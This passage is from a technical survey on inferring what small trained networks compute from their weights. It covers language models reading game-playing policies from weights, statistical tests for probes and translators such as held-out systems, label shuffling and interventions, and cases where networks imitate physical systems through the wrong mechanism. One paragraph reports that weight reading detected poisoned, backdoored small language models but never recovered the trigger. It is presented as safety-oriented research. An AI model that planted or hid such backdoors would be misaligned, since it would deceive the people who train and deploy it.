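In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could use a small network's weights alone to name the game the network plays. A general language model can attempt this without labelled pairs, but the name may come from memory instead of the weights, as it did for Ahmed's reordered image classes.

Crayton (2026), in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, made recognition much less useful by asking for behaviour that can be checked exactly. The networks play a game in which two players repeatedly choose between two actions, such as cooperating and defecting. Each network carries out a state machine, a rule that moves between a few internal states and assigns an action to each. Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, needs two states. Each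 network is recurrent, with 32 hidden units and 1,218 weights. A mid-size open model, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, received the weights as text and had no tools.

In the first task, the model had to give the network's action after each of 15 histories, covering every sequence of zero to three opponent moves. It got all 15 right in 34 of 36 replies, but these covered only twelve networks, with three replies for each.

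All 21 replies were correct when the weights came straight from a compiler, and 13 of 15 were correct when Crayton disguised the construction by reordering, rescaling and padding the hidden units. Both wrong replies were about the same network and gave the correct actions shifted by one place, so the disguise probably didn't stop the model from reading the weights.

Several controls argue against memorisation:

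- Guessing gets all 15 actions right only once in 32,768 tries.
- Some networks carried out randomly generated machines that have no familiar name, and 10 of 12 replies on these were right.
- After Crayton shuffled the weights of some networks, which leaves no known strategy to recognise, all six replies were right.
- The model also had the option of naming the strategy, and did this correctly in only 30 of 36 replies. It can't have derived all the actions from the name.

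The second task was to recover the whole state machine. Crayton compared each answer with the network on every sequence of up to ten opponent moves, and 62 of 66 answers matched the network on all of them. This task also included networks trained by gradient descent. On the six machines available in all versions, the model recovered 16 of 18 from compiled weights, all 18 from disguised weights and all 18 from trained weights.

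That is the most direct comparison of compiled and trained weights so far, and it shows no loss. But it doesn't support the translators above, because this model was never fitted on compiled weights. The trained networks were also the easier cases, since training failed to reproduce the two largest machines exactly.

The networks' small size is probably the main reason for these results. One step of such a network takes at most 1,184 multiplications, many of them by zero in the compiled versions, so a language model can work through it in its written reasoning. Networks this small can also be recovered without reading the weights. A simple search that only observed the networks' behaviour recovered all eight machines it was tested on after 256 probes. The model was much worse at finding faults. When Crayton changed one output of a working network, the model located the error in 5 of 18 replies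 and repaired the network in 4.

The image classifiers that Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 are about a hundred times larger, with some 125,000 parameters. The standard version needs roughly 2.9 million multiplications to process one picture, far too many to work through in a reply. Claude still made some impressive local deductions. From the normalization statistics of barely trained networks, it correctly inferred that training had stopped after about three steps. But it mistook a network that classifies satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal photos, and interpreted the output for trees as "frog". In its replies, it said it had followed only a small part of the middle layers.

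Goworek and colleagues report that two language models independently turned a network that plays the video game Breakout into Python code, which chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. But GPT-6 Astra had written that network's weights directly, and Goworek and colleagues observe that such networks behave like compiled programs. They found that the language models rely mostly on the input layer when given trained networks.

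The same study tried weight reading as a safety check. In 10 of 10 runs, Astra picked out a small language model that had been poisoned during training, and in 7 of 10 it picked out one poisoned by additional training afterwards. It never found the trigger or described the harmful behaviour.

If long arithmetic is the obstacle, a calculator should help. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) compares language models given a clinical prediction network's weights alone, its weights and a calculator, or its predictions and a calculator. It attributes better performance to the computation rather than to access to the weights. *Weight Oracles* (2026) also uses ordinary code for part of the arithmetic, and trains a 3-billion-parameter language model specifically to read small transformers. Ahmed cites accuracies of up to 99% when this model simulates transformers it hadn't seen before.

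*LoRAcles* fine-tuned language models on small sets of documents, then trained other language models to answer questions about those documents from the weight changes alone. The labels are known because the researchers chose the documents. The weights come from real training, so the method does not have to generalize from compiled weights to trained ones. However, the answers describe what a model has learned, not the program it runs.

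## Testing whether a translation is real

A translator can score well without recovering the true variables. It may have memorised its training systems, for example, or it may return a pendulum's rescaled length as its mass. Each test below catches errors that the earlier ones miss, and the easiest to run come first.

| Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| 1. Hold out whole systems | The score drops once no test system appears in the fitting set |
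| 2. Shuffle the true variables among systems | Shuffled labels score about as well as real ones |
| 3. Use untrained networks | They score about as well as trained ones |
| 4. Predict the true variables straight from the recordings | The direct regression does as well or better |
| 5. Break correlations between true variables | Errors are large where the usual pattern is reversed |
| 6. Try weaker and stronger translators | Only a strong one works, and it also fits random labels |
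| 7. Simulate from known values, refit and compare | The estimates don't follow the known values |
| 8. Retrain from new random starts | Estimates for the same system change a lot |
| 9. Go outside the training range | Errors grow sharply beyond it |
| 10. Change the learned parameters | Behaviour doesn't change as the true variable predicts |

Many of these tests come from research on probes, small models that predict a property of a network's input, such as a word's part of speech, from the network's activations. The same statistical problems arise when a model makes predictions from parameters instead of activations.

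### Hold out whole systems

Suppose a laboratory trains 20 networks on each of ten pendulums. If it divides the 200 networks at random into a fitting set and a test set, nearly every pendulum will have networks in both. A translator could then recognise each pendulum and return its mass without finding a general relation between parameters and mass. All the networks and recordings from one pendulum therefore belong in the same set.

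*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a stricter test. It trains probes to predict how a language model judges people in eight types of short story, each time leaving one type out of training and testing the probes on it. The equivalent for pendulums would be to leave out all those built in one workshop and test on them.

The held-out systems must also play no part in choosing the translator's settings. If the claim concerns new systems, they must stay out of the training of any shared network too. (The scores for the arterial pulse waves come with no mention of held-out people.)

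### Ten systems and 12 learned parameters

If each of ten pendulums has 12 learned parameters, a linear translator has 13 adjustable numbers, including its intercept. It can therefore almost always fit the ten masses, or any ten random numbers, exactly, with an R² of 1.

One can expose the problem by fitting the translator on nine pendulums, using it to estimate the mass of the tenth, and repeating this with each pendulum left out in turn. The table gives the expected results for a simple case, in which the parameters vary independently and equally around zero and the mass is an exact weighted sum of them. Masses are measured from their average, so the translator needs no intercept. Of all the exact fits, it uses the one with the smallest coefficients.

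| | Real masses | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| R² on the pendulums used for fitting | 1 | 1 |
| Expected R² on left-out pendulums | 0.75 | −4.5 |

Nine pendulums determine the coefficients in only nine of 12 directions. With real masses, the translator misses the variation in the other three, which is a quarter of the total. With random labels, it fits the noise with large coefficients, and the expected squared error is 1 + 9/(12 − 9 − 1) = 5.5 times the variance of the labels.

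Even the 0.75 falls to about 0.3 if errors in weighing the pendulums have a tenth of the variance of the masses. Using 20 pendulums prevents an exact fit, but random labels still give an average R² of 12/19, or 0.63, on the systems used for fitting.

In practice, one gets random labels by shuffling the real masses among the pendulums, which preserves their average and spread. A single shuffle can do well by luck, so the test needs many. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a study in which standard brain-scan analysis found responses to social emotions in a dead fish, gives the formula for the result. If $k$ of $B$ shuffles score at least as well as the real labels, then

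$$p = \frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

If none of 99 shuffles does as well as the original order, $p$ is 0.01. Very small studies can't reach a $p$ that low. Blanke and Lelarge trained on four cartpoles, which have only 24 possible orders, so even the best result would occur by chance one time in 24.

The shuffle has to preserve any grouping in the data. All 20 networks trained on one pendulum must receive the same new label. If one laboratory built mostly heavy pendulums and another mostly light ones, shuffling across both also destroys the link between laboratory and mass, so a translator that only recognises the laboratory would pass. Shuffling within each laboratory keeps that link and exposes such a translator. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control. Its probes predict whether an intervention at some point in a chain of reasoning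 will lead to a right answer. Interventions at early points succeed more often, so one of its controls shuffles labels only among states at the same position.

### Untrained networks and direct regression

Shuffling shows whether the parameters are related to the true variable, but not whether training created the relation. Testing the translator on the networks' weights before training helps check this. If the networks are trained separately from random starting weights, those weights should contain no information about the pendulum. If the translator works on them anyway, such information has leaked into the starting weights, for example because networks for heavy pendulums were given a different starting scale.

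Activations are different because even an untrained network passes on some information about its input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a test in which linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model's activations for their names. R² was about 0.45 for the vectors that represent the words before any processing, and still about 0.38 after those vectors had passed through layers with random weights. The trained layers did better than the random ones, but comparing them only with guessing would have greatly overstated what training added. In a second test, probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer of a trained model, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on copies of the model with randomly reset weights.

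For a shared network of CAMEL's form, an untrained network can even give a perfect translation. Suppose that every pendulum goes through the same motions. Let the rows of $V$ be the network's features at those motions, and let $a$ and $b$ list the values of $\ddot q$ and $g \sin q$. The torques are $u = Ia + mb$, so least squares gives

$$w = (V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top u = I\,w_a + m\,w_b$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the best fits to $a$ and $b$. This holds for any features, including random ones that predict the torque badly. Unless $w_a$ and $w_b$ are proportional, a linear translator then recovers inertia and mass exactly from noise-free recordings. The result shows that the recordings contain both variables, but not that training found the right functions. Giving each pendulum different motions makes this a real test, because $w_a$ and $w_b$ then change from one pendulum to the next unless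 the features fit the torque well.

The direct regression uses the same labelled systems and the same split, but its input is the recordings or simple summaries of them. If it matches the translator, the translation may be correct, but the network wasn't needed. If the translator does much better than a good direct regression, and the networks were trained separately, that is a reason to check for a leak, because the recordings are such a network's only legitimate source of information about its pendulum. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* includes a similar baseline that uses only the words of the story. For three of the five language models tested, the probes beat this baseline in most of the layers.

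A translation has to be compared with measured values, not with the network's own output. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Fidelity Isn't Accuracy*, trained a network to predict people's medical costs and then fitted a linear model to the network's predictions. The linear model matched those predictions with an R² of 0.92. Against the real costs, its R² was 0.78, compared with 0.87 for the network. A linear model fitted directly to the data also had an R² of 0.78, so the small part of the network's function that the first linear model missed accounted for all of the network's advantage.

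### When true variables rise together

Now suppose the pendulums differ in length. Four of them have masses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 kg and lengths of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 m, so the mass in kilograms is always twice the length in metres. Each swings freely from a light rod, so its motion depends on its length and not on its mass. If training produces one system-specific parameter, $w$, equal to the length, the translator $\hat m = 2w$ gives the exact mass of these pendulums and of any held-out ones that follow the same pattern. It also easily outperforms a translator fitted to shuffled labels.

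A crossed design combines each mass with each length:

| True mass | Length | Estimated mass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 0.5 m | 1 kg |
| 1 kg | 2 m | 4 kg |
| 4 kg | 0.5 m | 1 kg |
| 4 kg | 2 m | 4 kg |

R² over these four is −1. Refitting the translator on them shows whether the fault is in the translator or in the network's parameters. The refitted translator can do no better than guess 2.5 kg every time, because $w$ contains no information about mass. If training had produced a second parameter that varied with mass, refitting would have found it.

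Even an imperfect correlation between true variables can inflate a translator's score. If mass and length have a correlation of 0.9, a translator that uses only length still gets an R² of 0.81 for mass. When a crossed design is impossible, as with patients, the translator should at least predict each variable better than a regression from the other true variables does.

In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) measured how much this matters for probes that read from a language model's activations whether a restaurant review praises the service. In the data used to fit the probes, opinions of service and food agreed in 90% of reviews. Klein then compared reviews with edited versions in which people had changed only the opinion of the food. Among probes statistically equivalent in accuracy to the best one, changing the opinion of the food moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the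 gap between good and bad service. Accuracy did not reveal this effect, because a score that adds half a point for good food to one point for good service still ranks every review with good service above every review with bad service.

When the two opinions were uncorrelated in the fitting data, the shift was 2% to 28% for the most accurate probes. Among the probes fitted on correlated data, choosing the probe by its accuracy on reviews where the opinions differ helped much less, lowering the average shift from 69% to 54%.

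The correlation can also be created by selecting the data. In ordinary product reviews, writing in the first person is unrelated to being negative. After Klein selected reviews so that the two went together, adding or removing a first-person reference changed the probes' scores for negative sentiment. *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (2025) found a related effect, in which some attributes were more closely correlated in the probes' readings than in reality.

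### How powerful should the translator be?

A translator that is too weak can miss a variable that the parameters determine. For a pendulum of length ℓ on a light rod, the motor's torque is

$$u = m\ell^2\,\ddot q + m\ell\, g\sin q$$

and training could produce $w_1 = m\ell^2$ and $w_2 = m\ell$. The length is then $w_1/w_2$ and the mass is $w_2^2/w_1$. No linear translator can compute either exactly. One that can divide will recover both, but a translator with so much freedom might also fit labels that have nothing to do with the network.

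*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addresses the same dilemma by measuring how much a probe can memorise. Its control task gives each word a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. A linear probe identified 97.2% of the real parts of speech and 71.2% of the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units did about as well on the real ones, at 97.3%, but it also identified 92.8% of the random ones. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units reduced memorising with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the most popular way of regularising probes, didn't help consistently.

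For pendulums, a control task would be to replace each pendulum's true mass with a random one, fit the translator on some of that pendulum's networks, and test it on the others. A high score would mean that the translator can recognise individual pendulums, so the real test must use pendulums whose networks were all left out of the fitting.

Control tasks also drew criticism. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the best model for such a task is a pure memoriser, and that the task removes real ambiguity, such as "love" being both a noun and a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) finds that accuracy on a control task falls substantially when the activations come from a random network, so the score depends on the activations as well as the probe.

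*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) starts instead from an ambiguity like the one in CAMEL's vectors. If two networks produce the same outputs through a linear last layer, under mild conditions an invertible matrix and a shift convert one network's final activations into the other's. A sensible family of probes should work equally well before and after such a change, and should have a limited number of coefficients so that it can't fit everything. Lee and Kondor prove that if sums and multiples of probes also count as probes, the only families of continuous functions with both properties are the polynomials up to some fixed degree, of which linear probes are the simplest useful case.

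This part of the theory applies directly to CAMEL's vectors, but not to the full weights of separately trained networks. It also excludes division, which the pendulum example above requires. A formula like $w_1/w_2$ is justified only if other evidence, such as a known equation, shows that the two parameters have the meanings the formula requires.

The number of coefficients grows quickly with the translator's degree. With 12 learned parameters, a linear translator has 13 coefficients and a full quadratic one has 91. In one of Lee and Kondor's experiments, probes predicted whether a subject and a verb agree in number from 60 scores computed from a language model's activations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a linear probe reached 0.76 and a full quadratic one 0.87. A quadratic probe restricted to a single product of two weighted sums did best, at 0.96, because the full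 quadratic probe had overfitted.

Stating the claim precisely resolves part of the debate. An engineer who only wants the mass can use any translator that passes the held-out and direct-regression tests. Claiming that the network itself stores the mass in a simple form requires a translator too weak to compute the mass itself.

### Parameter recovery

Real systems often have no labels to test against, so parameter recovery uses simulated data instead. Researchers choose the true values, simulate data from them, fit the whole model to that data and compare the estimates with the chosen values. For a pendulum, the simulated recordings should be as short and as noisy as the real ones.

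*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of test to a model of how far ahead people plan. In the main task, 52 people guided a figure across a simulated road. The model of each person contains four policies, which plan 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps ahead, and a small network called a router that sets the probability of each policy in each situation. The team computed several measures per person from the router, including depth variability, which is high if the person looks further ahead in some situations than in others, and how evenly the person uses the four depths overall.

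The team then ran each participant's fitted model on the same maps and fitted a new router to its moves. They compared the original and recovered values by rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the participants in the same order. The correlation was 0.83 for the overall spread of depths but only 0.59 for depth variability.

In a second simulation, the team replaced each router with one that used the person's average mix of depths in every situation, so the true depth variability was zero. The refitted routers still gave a median depth variability of 0.25, compared with 0.43 for the original routers. So more than half of a typical estimate can appear even when the true value is zero. The simulation also weakens a result about personality. Depth variability had a correlation of −0.30 with anxiety in the real data, and the correlation was still −0.24 in the simulation. Kim and colleagues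 conclude that differences in people's average depths could produce the correlation on their own.

A recovery test checks only the fitting steps it repeats. Kim and colleagues kept the four policies fixed and refitted only the router. In a second task, highway driving, this recovered how much a person's planning depth changed near another car, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.84. But when they retrained the whole model, the same measure correlated only 0.17 to 0.28 between runs.

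### New random starts and unfamiliar systems

Each run should therefore repeat the whole procedure, including training the network and refitting the translator, and the final estimates should then be compared. If three runs estimate the same pendulum's mass at 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 kg, the random start matters little. If they give 1.9, 3.0 and 4.2 kg, the average may still look right, but any single run is unreliable, even if its R² across all pendulums is high. Failed runs should also be reported, unless a rule that doesn't use the true variables can exclude them.

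The next test uses systems outside the training range. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) does this for probes on simulated physical systems, setting values such as the mass of a central star or the strength of gravity outside the range the network was trained on. A good result suggests that the translator has captured how the parameters depend on the variable, not just a local approximation. A bad result could come from the network or the translation, so it helps to check first whether the network still imitates the new system well. If it does, the translation is at fault. Either way, the translator may still be usable within its range.

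### Changing the learned parameters

All the tests so far compare estimates with true values. We can instead intervene by changing $w$ so that the estimated mass rises by 1 kg, then observe what the network does. The translator's own estimate can't serve as a check, because we chose the change to $w$ to raise it.

For the driven pendulum with the distance to the mass as one unit, raising $m$ by 1 while keeping $I$ fixed should add $g \sin q$ to the torque, whatever the acceleration. With $g$ rounded to 10, the added torque is 0 when the pendulum hangs straight down, 5 at 30 degrees from vertical and 10 when it is horizontal. If the added torque also depends on the acceleration, the change has altered the inertia too. The translator that returned twice the length as the mass fails an equivalent test on free swings, because "adding mass" makes its network swing more slowly, although mass has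 no effect on a free swing.

The direction of the change needs care. In the earlier worked translation, the two true variables were $2w_1 + w_2$ and $w_1 + 3w_2$. Moving $w$ by (2, 1), along the first variable's own coefficients, raises both variables by 5. Moving it by (3, −1) raises the first by 5 and leaves the second unchanged. (CAMEL's inverse map gives such directions directly.)

*Shaping Persistent Representations from Independent Interactions* (2026) applies a similar test to simulated springs, but instead of swapping parameters, it swaps a learned description of the system's physics for one from a system with different mass, drag or stiffness. The starting state stays the same. After the swap, the network's predictions moved towards what a simulator gives for the new value. In the simulator, changing the stiffness affects only how the bodies move relative to each other, but this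 relative motion made up only 64% to 70% of the network's response. The rest was movement of the bodies' common centre, which a spring between them can't cause.

Interventions that should have no effect are useful checks. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) includes several of these controls. In one, halving or doubling the mass of a simulated pendulum without drag did not change the measured prediction errors. For the motor-driven pendulum, doubling the estimates of both $I$ and $m$ should double every torque and leave the free swing unchanged.

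If the intended change doesn't happen, the translation may still be right, because a network can store a variable in several places. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) tried to change the direction of motion encoded in a video model's activations. Changing the activations along one to five directions left the encoded angle more than 50 degrees from the target on average, while using about 20 directions brought it to within 12 degrees.

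The result of deleting a direction is even harder to interpret. Suppose $w_1$ and $w_2$ both equal the mass and the translator uses only $w_1$. Setting $w_1$ to zero makes the translator fail, but one refitted on $w_2$ works perfectly. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found this pattern in every network tested. In one that tracks bracket nesting depth, deleting the probe's direction removed nearly a third of the network's accuracy, yet a refitted probe still identified the depth perfectly. Jiang proposes deleting directions until no linear probe works, then comparing the damage with that from deleting equally many random directions. In two pretrained models, deleting directions this way removed 71% and 89% of the accuracy, while the random deletions removed less than 3%.

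Passing an intervention test doesn't prove that a translation is real if the translator is too flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm, even under interventions. With flexible maps, language models with random weights scored 100% on an intervention test for a task they couldn't do. An intervention test therefore needs a simple translator, and a run on an untrained network to show that the test can fail.

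## Networks that imitate a system well and encode it differently

A network can imitate a system almost perfectly while using a different mechanism. A translator fitted to that network may then return wrong values or find nothing that corresponds to the true variable. Symmetries explain only some of these differences in mechanism, because networks that agree on the training data can also compute different functions.

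### One task, several solutions

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 10,000 recurrent networks of just two neurons, each from its own random start. The two activities $x$ follow

$$\dot{x} = -x + W\tanh(x)$$

and training adjusted the four weights in $W$ so that activity starting at (1, 0) would be at (0, 1) after 10 units of time. Some of the trained networks come to rest near the target. Others circle through it repeatedly, and others pass it once and then fade to zero.

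A version without the tanh shows how this can happen. If $W$ has 1 on the diagonal and −ω and ω off the diagonal, the activity moves around a circle at speed ω. It reaches (0, 1) at time 10 after a quarter turn if ω = 0.157, or after one and a quarter turns if ω = 0.785. The two networks are on opposite sides of the circle at time 5, but the training error depends only on the activity at time 10, so it is zero for both.

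The team also trained 400 larger networks on each of three tasks from neuroscience. In one task, the network receives two pulses and has to send a third after a wait equal to the interval between the first two. Some networks timed both intervals with the same sequence of activity, while others used a separate sequence for each. The outputs of the two groups matched on the trained intervals of 20 to 50 steps. But when the second pulse came much later than in training, a network that reused its sequence responded before the pulse arrived.

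The 400 networks for each task fell into only a few types. These networks had more freedom than most in this field because they only had to produce the right output, not match recorded activity. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* later compared trained networks by behaviour, activity over time and weights, and found that variation in activity and variation in behaviour don't necessarily go together.

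### Spare units

Networks with more units than they need can differ internally even when they compute the same function. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) studied which inputs produce similar hidden activity, a pattern researchers often use to compare networks with brains. Adding a unit with an outgoing weight of zero changes this pattern without affecting the output. The team added, duplicated and rescaled units to build networks with exactly the same function but nearly uncorrelated patterns. They also built networks with different functions but highly correlated patterns.

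Under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights provably leaves only one pattern of activations. Rescaling the unit for the trolley's right-hand spring doesn't change the push, but the sum of the squares of its weights and bias is smallest when the incoming weight is about 1.88. The weights can still vary, because two copies of the unit can share its effect in any proportion without changing the total sum of squares, as long as each copy is scaled to minimize its own sum. A penalty on large weights should therefore help a translator that reads activations more than one that reads raw weights.

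### Two equations, one butterfly

*Distinguishing indistinguishable attractors* (Prosperino, Ma and Räth, 2026) compares the Lorenz-63 system, which traces a butterfly shape, with a "Lorenz analogue" whose butterfly looks the same to the eye. The two systems have different equations, and no change of parameters or coordinates turns one into the other.

The team used a reservoir computer, a recurrent network whose internal weights are random and fixed, so regression fits only the output weights. They refitted it on a moving window of 5,000 points and compared the distribution of output weights with the distributions from ordinary Lorenz data. After the data switched to the analogue, the difference became significant within 2 points for one coordinate, 11 for another and 94 for the third. Two standard measures of chaotic motion needed roughly 800 and 1,700 points to detect the switch, and two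 deep-learning detectors never detected it.

A network that reproduces the butterfly may have learned the wrong equations, and its parameters can reveal a difference that isn't visible in a plot. Output weights can be compared across fits because the random internal weights are the same in every fit, which gives each output weight a fixed role. The comparison detects a change but doesn't identify the new equation. Two points out of 5,000 provide little information about a new system, so the earliest alarms probably reflect a poor fit at the switch.

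### Recording only some of the neurons

Brain recordings usually miss most of the circuit. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) tests the consequences on two simulated circuits that add up an input over time. One is a line attractor, in which one pattern of activity excites itself just enough not to fade. The other is a feedforward chain, in which no pattern sustains itself and the memory lasts because each pattern triggers the next.

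The two differ in the eigenvalues λ of their connection matrices. If a single neuron's activity fades over a time τ, a pattern of activity with a real eigenvalue λ below 1 fades over τ/(1 − λ). A line attractor has one eigenvalue close to 1, and if that eigenvalue is 0.99, its pattern fades over 100τ. In the chain, every eigenvalue is zero.

The team recorded 5% of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a linear model with five hidden variables to each recording. Both models reproduced the recorded activity extremely well, and in both the slowest pattern lasted more than 64 times as long as the next slowest. This gap indicates a line attractor, which the chain does not have, so the model of the chain had the wrong mechanism.

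A simpler chain, driven by noise, shows where the error comes from. Each neuron receives input only from the next one along, and we record the first three. These are the true connections among them, and the ones that the fit approaches as the chain gets longer:

$$\text{true: }\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&1\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{fitted: }\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&1\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The third neuron gets its input from a fourth that nobody recorded. The fit replaces that input with self-excitation of strength 1, which creates an eigenvalue of 1 and a memory that never fades. Recording for longer doesn't help, because the fit gives this result even with an unlimited recording.

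The problem doesn't affect every circuit. If the connections are symmetric, the fit never overestimates how long activity lasts, and a line attractor can still be recognised from 5% of its neurons. But for non-linear circuits with strongly one-way connections, four common fitting methods all produced the wrong long-run behaviour, including cycles that the true circuit didn't have. Adding hidden units to stand for the missing neurons didn't remove the errors, although adding ghost particles had worked in one of the particle systems. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, a collection of simulated datasets for testing such models, warns that accurately reconstructing neural activity can be an unreliable sign that a model has the correct dynamics.

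### What a wiring diagram adds

Knowing a network's wiring rules out some wrong mechanisms, but often not all. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) developed a theory of the solutions that remain when the connections are known but the properties of individual neurons are not. They trained one network to reproduce the activity of another with the same connections but different neuron properties. According to the abstract of a talk by Beiran on the neuroscience seminar site World Wide (2024), the wiring alone often does not determine the activity, but adding recordings from a small subset of neurons can be enough to determine it. The theory also indicates which neurons are most useful to record.

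A single neuron shows why both kinds of data matter. Suppose it excites itself through a connection of measured strength 2, but we don't know its gain, the factor that converts its activity into a signal. A gain of 0.4 gives an eigenvalue of 0.8 and a memory of 5τ, while a gain of 0.49 gives an eigenvalue of 0.98 and a memory of 50τ. The wiring diagram is the same in both cases, but a short recording of the neuron would distinguish them.

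Even a rough wiring diagram can help a model recover the true connections. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) fitted models to a simulated zebrafish brain. An unconstrained model largely missed the true input from one group of neurons to another and used false connections within the receiving group instead. A model that also received a yes-or-no list of the possible connections between the groups recovered the pattern of their signs and strengths. The density of connections probably matters too, since *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* reports that models based on wiring are more likely to succeed when neurons are sparsely connected.

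Qian and colleagues consider directly perturbing the neurons the most conclusive check. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) gives this some theoretical support by proving that models of stimulated neural activity can recover the hidden state up to an affine map (a matrix and a shift). A linear translator with an intercept can correct for that map. One assumption of the proof is that different hidden states always give different noise-free recordings.

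### Accurate orbits, wrong gravity

The best-known example of a mismatch comes from planetary motion. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model received the positions of the planets and their sun, with each coordinate sorted into one of 7,000 bins, and predicted the next positions. Its R² on new solar systems was above 0.9999.

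The team then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the gravitational force on each planet of our own solar system, using 1% of the true forces as examples. The predictions were poor. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression to find the law behind its answers. For five different samples of solar systems, the search returned five different laws. One was

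$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$$

which doesn't contain the distance at all, and neither do two of the others. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

Some of this failure may be unavoidable. As with the real planets, a light planet's orbit doesn't determine its mass, and so doesn't determine the force. That could explain a wrong dependence on mass, but not a missing dependence on distance. The result also concerns what the network learns easily from a few examples, so it doesn't prove that the parameters lack information about the force.

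The same paper suggests why a network can predict well even if it represents the system poorly. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, then fine-tuned them to output the whole board. The predicted boards often contained errors, but they frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the true boards. A network doesn't need to distinguish between two boards with the same legal moves to predict those moves.

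### Replies that change the training

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the bins. A transformer starts with an unrelated random vector for each bin, so it has to learn from data which bins are close in space. In the published orbit model, the best linear estimate of a coordinate from the learned vectors had an R² of only 0.86, which makes distances hard to compute.

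They replaced the bins with continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training, so that small errors wouldn't build up in long forecasts. Then they varied how many past positions the transformer could use:

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Two positions are enough because, for a short time step Δt,

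$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a_t\,\Delta t^2$$

where $a_t$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A network that has only $r_t$ and $r_{t-1}$ must compute something equivalent to $a_t$. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve. The longer history also gave more accurate forecasts, so the network that imitated the orbits best was not the one that represented the force best.

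This improvement is real, but the problem was easier because every orbit in the new dataset had the same central mass. The force therefore depended on position alone, and the network never had to infer a mass. The scores come from linear probes on activations, and each is the best over all layers. The ellipse describes the same motion in other variables, so it isn't a mistake. A translator could use it if the experimenter wanted the orbit's size.

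*Where Structure Enters a World Model* kept the bins and the original training method but added a second task, predicting each planet's angular momentum. This improved the orbit forecasts, even though the part of the network that outputs angular momentum isn't used to forecast. Another version, which computes each body's movement from its distance and motion relative to the others, also forecast better than an otherwise matching model. But according to the paper, a better estimate of a physical quantity doesn't automatically make long forecasts more reliable.

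### Accurate values, wrong law

Even a translation that gives accurate values can hide a wrong mechanism. Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, used the standard equations for the electrical pulse of a nerve cell. The voltage depends on three hidden variables called gates, $n$, $m$ and $h$, each of which follows

$$\dot{x} = \frac{x_\infty(V) - x}{\tau_x(V)}$$

so a gate moves towards a level set by the voltage $V$, at a speed set by its time constant $\tau_x$. The team trained networks on current and voltage alone, then fitted a translator from the networks' hidden state and the voltage to the gates.

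With three hidden variables, the mean R² for the gates was 0.995 on new recordings from the same kinds of experiment. On unfamiliar kinds of experiment it fell to 0.38, and using six hidden variables raised it to 0.84. In experiments where the voltage was under external control, R² for the fast gate $m$ exceeded 0.99, but the voltage alone gave 0.976, so the high score was weak evidence about what the network had learned. The rate of change implied by the network also did not match the true equation.

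Time constants explain part of the gap. In a gate's equation, an error of 0.01 in the gate's estimated value produces an error of 0.01/τ in its rate of change, which is 0.002 per millisecond when the time constant τ is 5 ms and 0.1 per millisecond when it is 0.1 ms. An error in the network's own dynamics adds to this or partly cancels it. With three hidden variables, the networks' 20-millisecond forecasts had a typical error of 0.45 standard deviations. They weren't excellent imitators, so the study is better evidence about R² than about perfect imitation.

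### When prediction does force recovery

In *Ontic State Recovery Through Prediction*, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue that a network can recover a system's true state by learning to predict. They define that state as the results of every possible measurement in a fixed set, so two systems with the same results are in the same state. A network compresses some of the results into a learned state and predicts others from it.

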